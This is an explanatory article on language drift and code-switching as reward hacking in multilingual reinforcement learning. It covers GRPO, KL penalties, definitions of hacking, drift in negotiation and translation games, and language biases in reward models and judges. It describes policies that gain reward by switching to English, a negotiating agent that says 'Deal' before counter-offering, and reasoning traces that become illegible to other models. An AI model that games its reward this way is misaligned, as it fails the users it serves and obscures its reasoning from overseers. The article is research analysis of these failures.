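# Language drift and code-switching as reward hacking in multilingual reinforcement learning

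## What is language drift, and when is it reward hacking?

Language drift is a change, during training, in which language a model uses or in how closely its text follows the form and meaning of ordinary language. In *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025), a model trained on arithmetic problems in Ukrainian began working through them in English, and its score on the Ukrainian problems rose.

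Nobody had asked for English, and the scoring did not rule it out. Whether using English counts as a fault depends on why it scored better and what the designers wanted. If it raised the score without serving what they wanted, it is usually called reward hacking.

### How reinforcement learning changes a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each from probabilities it computes. It first learns these from a very large body of text, usually with more English in it than anything else. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the model produces responses of its own, a scoring procedure gives each response a number, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The model in training is called the policy, written π(y | x): the probability of response y to prompt x. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) writes the aim of training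 as

maximize: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π_ref)

where r is the reward and the second term, the KL penalty, is a cost for moving the policy's probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage.

The reward can come from a reward model, a network trained on people's preferences between pairs of responses to give each response a single number. It can also come from an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares responses. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) warns that the policy inherits the judge's blind spots and linguistic biases. A third source is a verifier, a program that checks the final answer against a known correct one. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a Chinese reasoning model, was trained with verifiers for mathematics and code because its developers had found learned reward models vulnerable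 to hacking in large training runs. The model had to put its final answer in a fixed format, such as a box, where a program could find it. A verifier of this kind checks only the boxed answer, so the language used in the rest of the response doesn't affect the score it gives.

Many of the experiments on drift use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the algorithm samples a group of responses and computes an "advantage" for each:

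A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

A model might sample four responses to a Ukrainian problem, three in Ukrainian that are wrong and one in English that is right. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the English response has an advantage of about +1.7 and each of the others about −0.6. When the reward depends only on the outcome, every token in a response gets the same advantage. The update therefore makes opening in English more probable, along with the correct arithmetic.

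*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that a group of responses that all score alike contributes almost nothing to training, however many are wrong. This also makes drift hard to undo, because once every sampled response is in English, none can earn a bonus for Ukrainian.

The KL penalty can be a weak safeguard against a change of language, though *DeepSeekMath* gives its standard purpose as limiting over-optimization of the reward model. Suppose the reference model answers Ukrainian prompts in English 10% of the time. A policy that always answers in English, and otherwise behaves as the reference model does when it uses English, has a KL divergence of ln 10, or about 2.3. With *DeepSeekMath*'s β of 0.04, the penalty is 0.09, so the switch improves the objective above only if it adds more than nine percentage points of accuracy. With *DeepSeek-R1*'s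 β of 0.001, a quarter of a point is enough. GRPO's rescaling of rewards changes the exact thresholds. *DeepSeek-R1* also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, which resets the penalty for any earlier drift to zero.

### Forms of drift

A complete change of language is the plainest form. Drift can also happen inside one language, when words stop meaning what they ordinarily mean. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, show a small model whose English reasoning confuses the price of a dog with the price of grooming it. They define drift as the average, over prompts, of the KL divergence from human language to the policy:

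LD(π) = average over x of KL( P_human(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) )

In this direction, the divergence is large when the policy gives almost no probability to things people would write. Nobody can compute P_human, so the paper uses the definition for proofs and in its experiments tests how well other models can follow the reasoning instead.

Code-switching is the mixing of two or more languages within one text, between sentences or inside them. The title of a 1980 paper by the linguist Shana Poplack gives an example: "Sometimes I'll start a sentence in Spanish y termino en español" ("and finish in Spanish"). Bilingual people do this routinely, so Sullivan and Koller doubt that language mixing is always drift in their sense. In *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024) reserve "code-switching" for this natural behaviour and call the unwanted kind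 "language confusion", such as a stray Chinese word in an English sentence. Here "code-switching" covers both, since counting words is not enough to distinguish them.

Translationese is text in one language that has the wording and structure typical of translation from another. A Spanish speaker would normally write *Se lavó las manos* for "She washed her hands". *Ella lavó sus manos* is grammatical and easy to understand, but the pronoun and the possessive follow the English.

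It also matters whether the drift happens in the answer or in the trace, the long stretch of working that a reasoning model writes first. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that an early version, R1-Zero, mixed English and Chinese within its traces. Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, found drift in the answers of their model for English and eight Indian languages. Reinforcement learning without any language term in the reward raised the share of English answers on a reading test in Indian languages from 8.7% to 91.7%. When they later added a language reward, they applied it only after the trace ended. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), on the same model family, justifies this on the grounds that English reasoning is acceptable as long as the user gets an answer in the right language. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Post-Training Change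 in Multilingual Reasoning?*, instead count a solution as delivered only if it is correct, runs to its end, and has its visible reasoning in the requested language, so a correct Ukrainian answer that follows an English trace would not count.

### Why a reward might favour one language

Let t be the target language, the one the user asked for or wrote in, and d the dominant language, the one with the largest share of the pretraining data. Let Q(m) be the average true quality of the policy's responses in language m, leaving aside whether m was the right language to use. Let e(m) be the average error the scorer makes on them, and F(m) the value the designers place on faithfulness to the requested language, which is highest when m = t. Then

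expected reward: R(m) = Q(m) + e(m)

designers' goal: G(m) = Q(m) + F(m)

and the gain from moving to the dominant language is

in reward: R(d) − R(t) = [Q(d) − Q(t)] + [e(d) − e(t)]

in the goal: G(d) − G(t) = [Q(d) − Q(t)] − [F(t) − F(d)]

The difference in Q is a capability gap, meaning the policy solves the task better in one language than in the other. The difference in e is a scoring gap, meaning equally good text gets different scores in different languages. F is an omitted requirement because it appears in the goal but not in the reward. Wang and colleagues call the true objective minus the measured reward the "proxy gap", which here equals F(m) − e(m).

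A capability gap and a scoring gap can look the same in reward figures alone. Suppose a policy gets 60% of problems right in English and 50% in Ukrainian, under a perfect verifier. Alternatively, suppose it gets 60% right in both, but the verifier rejects one in six correct Ukrainian answers, perhaps because they use a decimal comma. In both cases the average rewards are 0.60 and 0.50, and the pressure towards English is the same. In real data, Raj and colleagues found that responses in Latin script earned 0.168 more reward on average than other responses to the same prompt. They treat this as only an association because the responses also differed in correctness, length and format.

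Even a direct test of capability can mislead. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a model seemed to do 17.5 points better in English than in Greek, but a check showed that the English test had an easier mix of questions.

Unlike the two gaps, an omitted requirement doesn't itself push the model toward a behavior, but it removes the resistance to other pressures that do. In a clear example from Li and colleagues, a small model kept to the requested language in 99.4% of non-English responses before reinforcement learning. Training with a reward for correctness and a penalty for overlong responses, but no language term, reduced this to 8.7%, while accuracy barely changed (61.4% before, 60.5% after). The pressure to switch languages may have come from response length, since 21.1% of non-English responses were cut off before they finished at the start of training, compared with 3.2%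 of English ones.

### Strict and broad definitions

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A measured reward is hackable with respect to the true reward if some change of policy raises the measured reward and lowers the true one. In one of their examples, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which are equally important. A reward that leaves out only the kitchen is not hackable, because no improvement in the measured reward makes the house dirtier overall. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together, even though the two omitted rooms matter more than the attic.

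The same test applies to language. With an accurate scorer and no language term, the reward conflicts with the goal when English improves the answer, but by less than the requested language is worth: 0 < Q(d) − Q(t) < F(t) − F(d). If the designers do not care which language the trace is in, F(t) − F(d) is zero, and a switch to English that raises accuracy is what they wanted.

People disagree over whether the harmful omission counts as hacking. Under a strict definition, it does only if the reward measures quality incorrectly, while a broad definition also includes cases where the reward leaves out something the designers wanted and training sacrifices it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, uses a broad definition that covers the exploitation of "omissions or artifacts", and it lists under-investment in unmeasured quality as a separate mechanism.

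| What makes the dominant language score higher | Strict definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap, and the designers do not mind the language | Not hacking | Not hacking |
| Capability gap, with faithfulness wanted but left out of the reward | Not hacking | Hacking, if faithfulness is worth more than the gain in quality |
| Scoring gap, with no real advantage in quality | Hacking | Hacking |

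Whether a policy counts as reward hacking can also depend on what it is compared with. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a policy as reward hacking only if its true reward is lower than the base policy's. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. Suppose a model starts at quality 0.40 in Ukrainian, and training could raise it to 0.50 in Ukrainian or 0.60 in English. If the reward measures only quality and the goal adds 0.15 for faithfulness, the goal scores are 0.55 for the starting model, 0.65 for the trained Ukrainian policy and 0.60 for the English one. The English policy scores higher than the trained Ukrainian policy on the reward but lower on the goal, so the reward is hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition. But the English policy still scores higher on the goal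 than the starting model, so it is not reward hacking under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*.

Training can also change how a policy writes a language without making it switch to another, because a reward model can score two ways of writing the same language differently. If the reward model learned its preferences mainly from English, it may score Ukrainian higher when it reads like translated English, and training would then push the policy towards translationese. If the reward model is barely sensitive to Ukrainian grammar, errors of case or agreement can accumulate without lowering the reward, or can accompany a higher reward if they come with something the model favours.

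### Measuring drift

The simplest measure is a word ratio, the number of target-language words divided by the number of all words. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* removes formulas, so that variables like x and y don't count as English, and then sorts the remaining words by script: Hangul for Korean, Cyrillic for Ukrainian, Latin for English. This method misses drift between languages that share a script, so a model that slid from Ukrainian into Russian would keep a perfect ratio. It can also overstate drift by counting loanwords as English. Some runs that mostly kept the target language still showed 15 to 20% English words, which the paper traces to short English connecting phrases and to technical terms in Latin letters. Many Korean engineers would write some of those terms the same way.

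Automatic language identification uses a classifier, typically one that guesses from short sequences of letters. It can tell Spanish from English, but closely related languages are harder. *CHALIS* (Tichý and Libovický, 2026) collects sentences that are correct in two languages, such as *Je to obrovský problém* ("It is a huge problem"), which is both Czech and Slovak. One common tool, OpenLID, labelled 91% of the Czech–Slovak sentences as Czech. Romanized text, meaning text in Latin letters from a language that normally uses another script, is even harder to identify. In the same paper, three of the four tools tested scored zero on Slavic text converted from Cyrillic to Latin letters. For Indian languages, *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* (Benton, Gutkin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier best accuracies of nearly 99% for native scripts and just over 80% for romanized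 text, and presents a training method that narrowed the gap. Hindi and Urdu, which normally use different scripts, are easy to confuse in Latin letters. If someone types Hindi in Latin letters, a reply in the same form is appropriate, but a script ratio would count it as English.

A single language label for a whole response also hides mixing. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) describes reasoning full of Chinese and English words that was still labeled as the target language because it contained just enough target-language cues.

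Marchisio and colleagues use two finer-grained measures. Their line-level pass rate is the share of responses in which a classifier finds every line in the right language. Their word-level pass rate is the share of those passing responses that contain no stray foreign word. The two rates need to be read together. If 99 of 100 replies to Arabic prompts are wholly in English and one is wholly in Arabic, the line-level rate is 1% but the word-level rate is 100%. Marchisio and colleagues combine the rates in a harmonic mean, which is about 2% in this example.

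Both rates miss some drift. The line test skips lines of four words or fewer, where the classifier is unreliable. For languages in non-Latin scripts, the word test looks only for words in an English dictionary, so it misses a Chinese word in a Korean sentence. It also ignores capitalized dictionary entries to avoid penalizing names and acronyms. For languages in Latin script, it looks only for characters from other scripts, so it misses an English word in a Spanish sentence. The prompt set also excludes prompts that call for equations or code, because language identification does badly on them, but much of the research on drift is in mathematics.

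None of these measures registers translationese or bad grammar. *Ella lavó sus manos* is 100% Spanish by every one of them.

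## What did research on communicating agents find about language drift?

Machine learning researchers first studied language drift in communicating agents, programs that exchange messages to complete a task. According to *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), a review of this research, linguists have studied drift in human languages since the early 20th century, and in both cases speakers adapt to one another. In the experiments below, the agents usually learned English from human examples first and then trained further on a reward for completing the task.

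### Negotiation and translation games

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained agents to negotiate in English over a few books, hats and balls. Each agent had its own private values for the items, totaling 10 points. The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 human negotiations, which made them fluent but too willing to compromise. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for the points they won.

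When training updated both agents, their messages diverged from human language. Lewis and colleagues limited this by training one agent against a frozen copy of the imitation model, and by adding an update on the human dialogues after every four reinforcement learning updates. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts human messages, still rose from 5.47 to 5.86. They note that the increase might reflect different choices about what to say rather than worse English.

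Even with its partner frozen, the trained agent learned tactics that worked less well on people. It averaged 7.1 points against the frozen partner and 4.3 against people, while the imitation model averaged 5.4 and 4.7. The trained agent tended to repeat the same demand in new words, and people often responded by walking away. The reward was inaccurate because the frozen partner gave in more easily than people do. The strongest agent, which also simulated the rest of the conversation before choosing a message, sometimes began with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, so its English was fluent but these phrases no longer always meant agreement. Lewis and colleagues suggest that it had learned to expect acceptance after these phrases, because messages that start with them usually come at the end of human dialogues.

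Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, built a game that makes drift easier to measure. Agent A translates a French image caption into English, and Agent B translates A's English into German. Both start as ordinary translation models trained on TED talks. During the game, B learns to predict the correct German from A's message, and A's reward is the log-probability that B gives to the correct German:

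reward for A = log p_B(correct German | A's English message)

This reward doesn't measure whether the message is English. Lee and colleagues also had human English captions, but in the game they used them only to measure drift. They used BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how closely the words and short phrases of a translation match a human one.

Training raised the German score from 16.3 to 24.5 and cut the English score from 27.2 to 12.4. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, A wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" several times. B still produced a good German sentence about an older man looking at the table, although it changed the jacket to a shirt. In one run, A began using "punk" to mean "child", and did so in 15 of the 35 captions whose English version contained "child", though nothing in the training data linked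 the two words.

About three-quarters of the improvement in German did not require any drift, since the score reached 22.4 when A was frozen and only B could adapt.

### Keeping the messages close to English

Lee and colleagues then added a second term to A's reward, the log-probability of the message under a separate English language model. This brought the English score back to between 21.6 and 25.1, depending on the language model's training text. But a fluency score doesn't measure whether a sentence means the right thing. In their example, "democracy is a political system" is good English but a poor way to say "2 elephants and 1 lion". Agents trained with this term also overused quotation marks, which are common in the text used to train language models but rare in captions. This suggests that the fluency score had flaws that training could exploit.

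To preserve meaning, Lee and colleagues added a third term to the reward for how well the message matched the image that the caption described. With both the language model and image terms, the English score reached 23.7 to 26.2, and they no longer found swaps like "punk" for "child". The image term added only one or two points to the score with the language model term alone, and without the language model term, the English score was 14.2. The German score rose to about 28 with both terms, compared with 24.5 under the plain reward. The drifted messages were therefore not the best way to do the task, though the added terms also gave agent A information that the plain reward lacked.

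Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, wanted a remedy that needed no images and no further human text. They started from iterated learning, a theory of how languages keep their structure as each generation learns from the one before. Someone who hears only a limited number of examples learns regular patterns more easily than irregular ones, so the regular patterns are more likely to survive. In the translation game, the method works as follows:

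1. Copy the current pair of agents, the students, to make a pair of teachers.
2. Train the teachers together on the task for 4,000 steps.
3. Have the teacher that writes English translate French captions, and train the matching student to imitate those translations, but for only 200 steps.
4. Train the student that reads English for 300 steps, so that it can understand its partner's new messages.
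5. Repeat from step 1 with the updated students.

The short imitation stage is meant to pass on what the teacher has learned about the task but not the teacher's odd usages. In most rounds, a separate language model assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's. The student carries over from one round to the next. When Lu and colleagues instead reset it to the original pretrained model each round, the task score soon stopped improving.

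Their main comparison was with supervised self-play, which trains on the task and the original human translations at the same time, with a weight α on the human data. The table gives each method's BLEU scores at the point in training where it did best in German.

| Training method | German (task) | English (messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 15.7 | 29.4 |
| Task, with the English writer frozen | 22.0 | 29.4 |
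| Task only | 27.1 | 14.5 |
| Supervised self-play, α = 0.1 | 27.4 | 19.2 |
| Supervised self-play, α = 1 | 27.4 | 29.7 |
| Supervised self-play, α = 5 | 24.6 | 30.8 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 28.3 | 29.4 |

Seeded iterated learning had the best German score and kept English at its starting level, but its advantage over well-tuned self-play was less than a point. When 22 people compared the English sentences, they did not clearly prefer either method. Both methods failed on rare words. For example, seeded iterated learning produced "a man that the datawall of the datad" for a man climbing a rock wall.

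Lu and colleagues had to keep their countermeasure against drift running throughout training. When they stopped it partway and continued with ordinary task training, the English score fell immediately while the German score kept rising. They trained the English writer by passing an approximate gradient back through its messages instead of using reinforcement learning, so optimizing for the task alone is enough to cause drift, even without reinforcement learning.

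In a follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) trained for longer and found that the English score of supervised self-play suddenly collapsed after about 150,000 steps. A larger α only delayed this. At the same point, the updates for the task and for the human text began to pull the model in opposite directions, though the experiment doesn't establish that this caused the collapse. Seeded iterated learning did not collapse, but it was worse at predicting human sentences. Combining the two methods, so that the teachers also train on human text, avoided the collapse and gave the highest English score.

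### Structural, semantic and pragmatic drift

The examples so far include broken grammar, words with new meanings, and fluent sentences that mislead a human partner. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, gave these different names and ways to measure them:

- **Structural drift** is a loss of fluency or grammar. They measure it by the log-probability of a message under a general language model.
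- **Semantic drift** is a loss of literal accuracy, as when "tree" comes to mean "ground". They measure it by the log-probability of the message under a model that also sees the image, and by word overlap with human captions.
- **Pragmatic drift** is a difference between what the speaker's message conveys to its partner and what it conveys to a person. As a rough measure, they compare how often the trained listener and human listeners understand the speaker correctly.

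They tested these measures in a game where a speaker describes one of two cartoon scenes and a listener has to pick the right one. The speakers started from a captioning model that had no information about the other scene. One method, reward fine-tuning, changed this model's weights to raise the listener's success. Another, reranking, left the model unchanged, drew 20 captions from it, and learned only which to send.

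Reward fine-tuning caused by far the most structural drift. The average log-probability of its messages fell to −442, compared with about −9 for the original captioner, and one message was mostly the word "camping" repeated. Adding a KL penalty raised the average to −11.8. The rerankers stayed between −9 and −10.2, as expected, since all their messages came from an unchanged model. Fine-tuning on the task also made the speaker less useful to people, who chose the right image 62% of the time with the fine-tuned speaker, 69% with the KL penalty, 78% with the best plain captioner and 86% with the best reranker.

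This was hard to detect from the trained listener's results. A speaker that learned only from the reward, starting with no English, succeeded 98% of the time with its own partner, while people did no better than chance. Even a speaker limited to human-written captions could drift pragmatically. Lazaridou and colleagues tested a reranker that chose among captions people had written for the correct image. As they let training change more parts of the two agents, the trained listener's success rose from 88% to 96%, while human success fell from 92% to 88%. In one game, the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both images. A person could only guess, but the trained listener picked the correct one. The agents had developed a private convention about when to use the sentence, which checking its grammar or accuracy could not reveal.

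Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, considered why the meanings of human words are fairly stable. Many people use the same words for many purposes, so a change that helps with one purpose may interfere with others. They studied pairs of agents in which an instructor writes a command and an executor carries it out.

In their simplest game, the instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends "push red" or "push blue", and the executor pushes a button. Let p be the probability that the instructor names the right button, and q the probability that the executor follows the ordinary meaning of the command. They succeed if both use the words normally or if both reverse them:

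probability of success = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If p is the probability that the instructor uses English correctly and q is the probability that the executor follows it correctly, Jacob and colleagues prove that training ends with the meanings reversed when p + q starts below 1. For example, if p is 0.3 and q is 0.6, the instructor is initially wrong 70% of the time, while the executor is right 60% of the time, so training changes the executor to fit the instructor's mistakes.

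The model can be extended with a second game in which the correct buttons are swapped, with its own instructor but the same executor. If both instructors start with the same habits, their effects on the executor cancel out at first. The instructors then adapt to the executor's meanings, and from then on both games reinforce those meanings. In this simple model, the executor never drifts if it starts with q above one half.

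They also tried this in a strategy game where the instructor chose from 500 fixed English commands, so that only meaning could drift. An executor trained on one version of the game sometimes built a spearman when told to build a swordman, a slightly weaker unit. Training on three versions of the game reduced such mismatches by about a third. It also raised the win rate from 48.4% to 60.7% when the executor worked with an instructor that imitated people. But it tripled the total amount of training. An executor given that much training on a single version reached 59.2%, so extra training might explain most of the improvement in that test.

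### What carries over to language models

The basic reward in these games measured only success at the task. It did not require ordinary English, just as a verifier that checks only whether an answer is correct does not require the requested language. But none of these rewards favored one human language over another, so the experiments provide little evidence about scoring gaps between languages such as English and Ukrainian.

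The three kinds of drift also don't fully cover a change of language. A correct English answer to a Ukrainian question is fluent and accurate, so measuring drift with a language model that knows English would show little structural or semantic drift. The loss would show up only in whether the user could understand the answer.

Sullivan and Koller take the term "language drift" from Lazaridou and colleagues and apply it to the reasoning traces of large language models. A reasoning model has no partner, but it uses its own trace to write the answer, so the trace only has to be useful to the model itself. Sullivan and Koller prove that the trace can drift without limit if the reward depends only on the final answer, whereas training to imitate a fixed set of texts limits the drift.

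To test this, Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on school mathematics, both by reinforcement learning and by imitation of written solutions. Other models then tried to guess each answer from part of the trace, without seeing the question. Llama's and Gemma's traces were harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after imitation. Versions of these two models trained by reinforcement learning from different random seeds also had more trouble following each other's traces than versions trained by imitation, much as the earlier agents developed private codes. Qwen's traces lost almost no legibility. Their explanation is that Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop after answering, while the other two had to find new ways to solve them. These findings are still tentative because they come from three models and one dataset.

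They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. The result depends on their definition of drift as a KL divergence. A model that always gives the one right answer assigns almost no probability to the other answers people might write, so it counts as having drifted very far even if its reasoning is in perfect English. The theorem therefore doesn't show that readable reasoning lowers accuracy, and they have not yet tested it in experiments. The translation games gave mixed results on whether limiting drift hurts performance. Lee and colleagues' added terms improved both the English and the German, while in Lu and colleagues' comparison, raising the weight on human text from 1 to 5 lowered the German score by almost three points.

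## Do reward models, judges and answer checkers treat languages equally?

Reward models, LLM judges and verifiers might favor one human language over another, unlike the rewards in the communication games. Researchers can check for this before training by comparing how they score matched texts in several languages.

The effect of unequal treatment on training depends on its form. If a reward model is worse at telling good Ukrainian from bad, that alone doesn't reward switching to English. If it instead adds two points to every English response, the effect depends on which languages appear among the sampled responses to a prompt. When all the responses are in English, GRPO cancels the bonus by subtracting the group average. When only some are, they get a larger advantage than equally good Ukrainian ones, and training pushes the policy towards English. The most relevant tests for language switching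 therefore keep the prompt fixed and vary the language of the response. Many available measurements instead compare exchanges entirely in one language with exchanges entirely in another.

### Accuracy in each language

Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) made an early broad comparison of reward models across languages in *M-RewardBench*. It builds on RewardBench, an English test that pairs a better and a worse response to each prompt and measures how often a reward model scores the better one higher. They translated about 2,900 RewardBench items into 23 languages with Google Translate, then used human checks to filter out bad translations.

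LLM judges did 3% worse on average in the other languages than in English. Models trained on preference data did more than 8% worse, and the largest drop was about 13%. Accuracy also varied much more across languages for some models than for others. GPT-4 Turbo, the best overall, ranged from 81.9% in Persian to 85.2% in French. URM, a reward model based on Llama 3.1, ranged from 64.0% in Hebrew to 79.8% in Spanish. Guessing would get about 50%. Among the ten best models, accuracy fell by about 6 points on chat and safety items but by only 2.3 points on reasoning, where there is usually an objectively correct answer.

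Part of the drop may come from the translations. When Gureja and colleagues used a weaker translation system, accuracy fell another one to three points.

Newer models score higher. *CroCo* (2026), a study of multilingual preference training, reports an average across the 23 languages of 90.8% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as a judge and 88.2% for the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, compared with 83.5% for GPT-4 Turbo. The separate scores for six Western European languages imply that the Skywork model averages about 91% on those six and 87% on the other 17, while the Qwen judge averages about 91% on both groups. These figures exclude English, so they do not show how much of English's lead remains.

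The 23 languages also leave out Swahili, Yoruba and most other languages with little training text. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a survey of LLM judges, found that only 8 of 33 papers drew at least half of their test languages from this group. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), which draws on 1.07 million scores, recommends that developers check both the judge and its prompting strategy separately in each language.

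Accuracy on translated items may also be a poor predictor of training results. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, trained the same model with GRPO under 17 reward models. Accuracy on M-RewardBench explained less than 10% of the variation in the trained models' scores on tests of cultural knowledge. Accuracy on the paper's own benchmark, which covers ten cultures in the matching languages, explained over 60%. English was not always the strongest language on that benchmark. Qwen3-235B, the best judge, scored 83.4% in German and 71.5% in English, though the questions differed between languages, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

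### Scores for the same content

A reward model can favor a whole language without any change in its accuracy. If it adds two points to every Hindi response, the better Hindi response still scores higher than the worse one. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) therefore compared the scores that four LLM judges and four reward models gave to the same prompts and responses in English and 22 other languages, mostly using the M-RewardBench translations.

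The reward models gave English the lowest average score of all 23 languages. Almost every scorer placed Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic near the top and Italian, French and Spanish near the bottom. The judges' averages differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale. The reward models tended to give higher scores to languages with less text in Common Crawl, a large collection of web text. The rank correlation between a language's average score and its share of Common Crawl pages was −0.81. Two further judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, showed the same pattern.

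One item was the question "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?" The better response challenged the premise and the worse one accepted it. Skywork-LLaMA-8B, a reward model, ranked them correctly in both English and Ukrainian, but it scored the worse response −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian. With a single cut-off score for all languages, 23% of the English safety responses passed, compared with 67% of the Ukrainian ones.

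Zhou, Resck and colleagues suspected that scorers give higher scores when they are uncertain. They measured uncertainty by how low a probability each reward model's underlying language model assigned to the text. Languages with less probable text did get higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.81. But uncertainty explains only part of the score differences between languages. A text's language still helped predict its score after they accounted for uncertainty, and within a single language, less probable chat responses tended to score lower.

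Translation might explain another part of the score differences, because the English texts are originals and the rest are translations. A general preference for translated text would give English the lowest score, but it would not explain why Hindi scored above Italian.

Zhou, Resck and colleagues warn that a policy could learn to raise its reward just by changing language. Their scores suggest that it would gain by switching from English to another language, the opposite of the drift in most of the training experiments described so far. However, they always changed the language of the prompt and response together, so their results do not show how a reward model would score an English response to a Hindi prompt.

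The differences may also be small among well-resourced languages. *CroCo* used the newer Skywork reward model to score one model's responses in seven European languages, including English. The average scores differed by at most 0.9 points between languages, while scores within each language had a standard deviation of about 6. The responses were not translations of one another, so differences in their quality could have hidden a difference in how the reward model treats the languages.

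An obvious correction is to use a separate cut-off for each language. Zhou, Resck and colleagues found that this closed 61% of the gap in pass rates on average. Part of the remaining gap came from items whose scores rose or fell more than others in a particular language, which a single correction per language can't fix. People can also get around separate cut-offs by code-switching. When the researchers put Hindi content inside an English frame, a language identification tool labeled 44% of the prompts as English. The cut-off for English was lower, and 75% of the mixed prompts passed it instead of the intended 50%.

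### Responses in a different language from the prompt

Zhang and colleagues came closer to the situation of a policy that might switch languages. They kept each prompt in its original language, translated the response into other languages, and compared the scores. Their measure of consistency is

consistency = exp(−k · |Δ|)

where Δ is the difference between the score of the translated response and that of the response in the prompt's own language, and k sets how quickly consistency falls as the difference grows. A value of 1 means that the two scores are equal.

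None of the reward models was fully consistent, and the prompt language that gave the most consistent scores varied by model. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B was most consistent with Chinese prompts. Two others, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, were most consistent with English prompts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that consistency follows the language that dominated pretraining, which they take to be Chinese for Qwen and English for Llama and Gemma. This is still a hypothesis, because the comparison covers only three models, which may also differ in the preference data used to train them. The measure also ignores the sign of Δ, so it does not show whether the translated response scored higher or lower.

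They do report elsewhere that responses scored lower when they were not in the language of the prompt. They attribute this to training data in which the prompt and response languages nearly always match. Such a reward model would penalize a policy for switching to English when answering Ukrainian prompts, so it would partly enforce the requirement to answer in the prompt's language, which a verifier leaves out.

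Better reward models may give less of this protection. Zhang and colleagues compared the effect of translating a response with the effect of changing an important cultural fact in it. The best models' scores changed a lot when the fact changed and only a little when the language did, while the reverse was true for weaker models. Zhang and colleagues count the first pattern as a strength, since someone may write a prompt in one language and want the answer in another. But a reward model whose scores hardly depend on the language of a response also does little to keep the policy in the language the user wanted.

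### Do judges prefer English?

Two studies from 2026 gave LLM judges a choice between an English answer and one in another language, and their results seem to conflict.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, used a multiple-choice exam that exists in English and 14 other languages. For each question, they gave seven judges the correct option and a wrong one. One of the two was in English and the other was in another language, and the instructions told the judges to ignore language. To separate a preference for English from general inaccuracy, they calculated

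English preference = accuracy when the correct answer is in English − accuracy when the correct answer is in the other language

A judge that is right 90% of the time in the first case and 70% in the second has an English preference of 20 points. A judge that is right 60% of the time in both cases is less accurate but has no preference.

When the question was in English, the judges favored the English answer in most cases. They differed when the question was in the other language, which is the case more relevant to drift. Aya-Expanse-32B almost always favored the English answer, while M-Prometheus-14B, a model trained specifically as a multilingual judge, almost always favored the answer in the language of the question. Prometheus 2, an earlier judge model, favored the English answer for some question languages but not others.

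Judges tend to favor text that is predictable to them, which might explain a preference for English. Zhou, Luo and colleagues tested this using perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model. The difference in perplexity between the two answers had a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 with the judge's preference. Adding the answers' language to a statistical model improved its predictions, especially for low-resource languages such as Yoruba. The researchers caution that noise in the perplexity measurements could have exaggerated this extra effect of language.

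The preference might also come from poor comprehension. When both answers were in the same language, the judges were least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba, and some were close to chance. A judge that handles Yoruba badly might choose a plausible English answer because it can't assess the Yoruba one. Using that judge's choices as a reward would still push a policy towards English.

In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) had four judges compare English answers with their Chinese translations. The answers were the better responses to the 419 prompts in LLMBar, a test of how well judges assess instruction following. The judges called a tie in 82 to 98% of comparisons. In the rest, all four chose Chinese more often than English. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the clearest preference, choosing Chinese in 15.0% of all comparisons and English in 2.6%.

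In another test, Yin gave the judges each prompt with a better and a worse response, all in English, all in Chinese, or all in a mixture of the two. Switching from English to Chinese or to the mixture changed 10.7 to 14.4% of the verdicts, depending on the judge. All four judges were most accurate in English, by 1.6 to 6 points.

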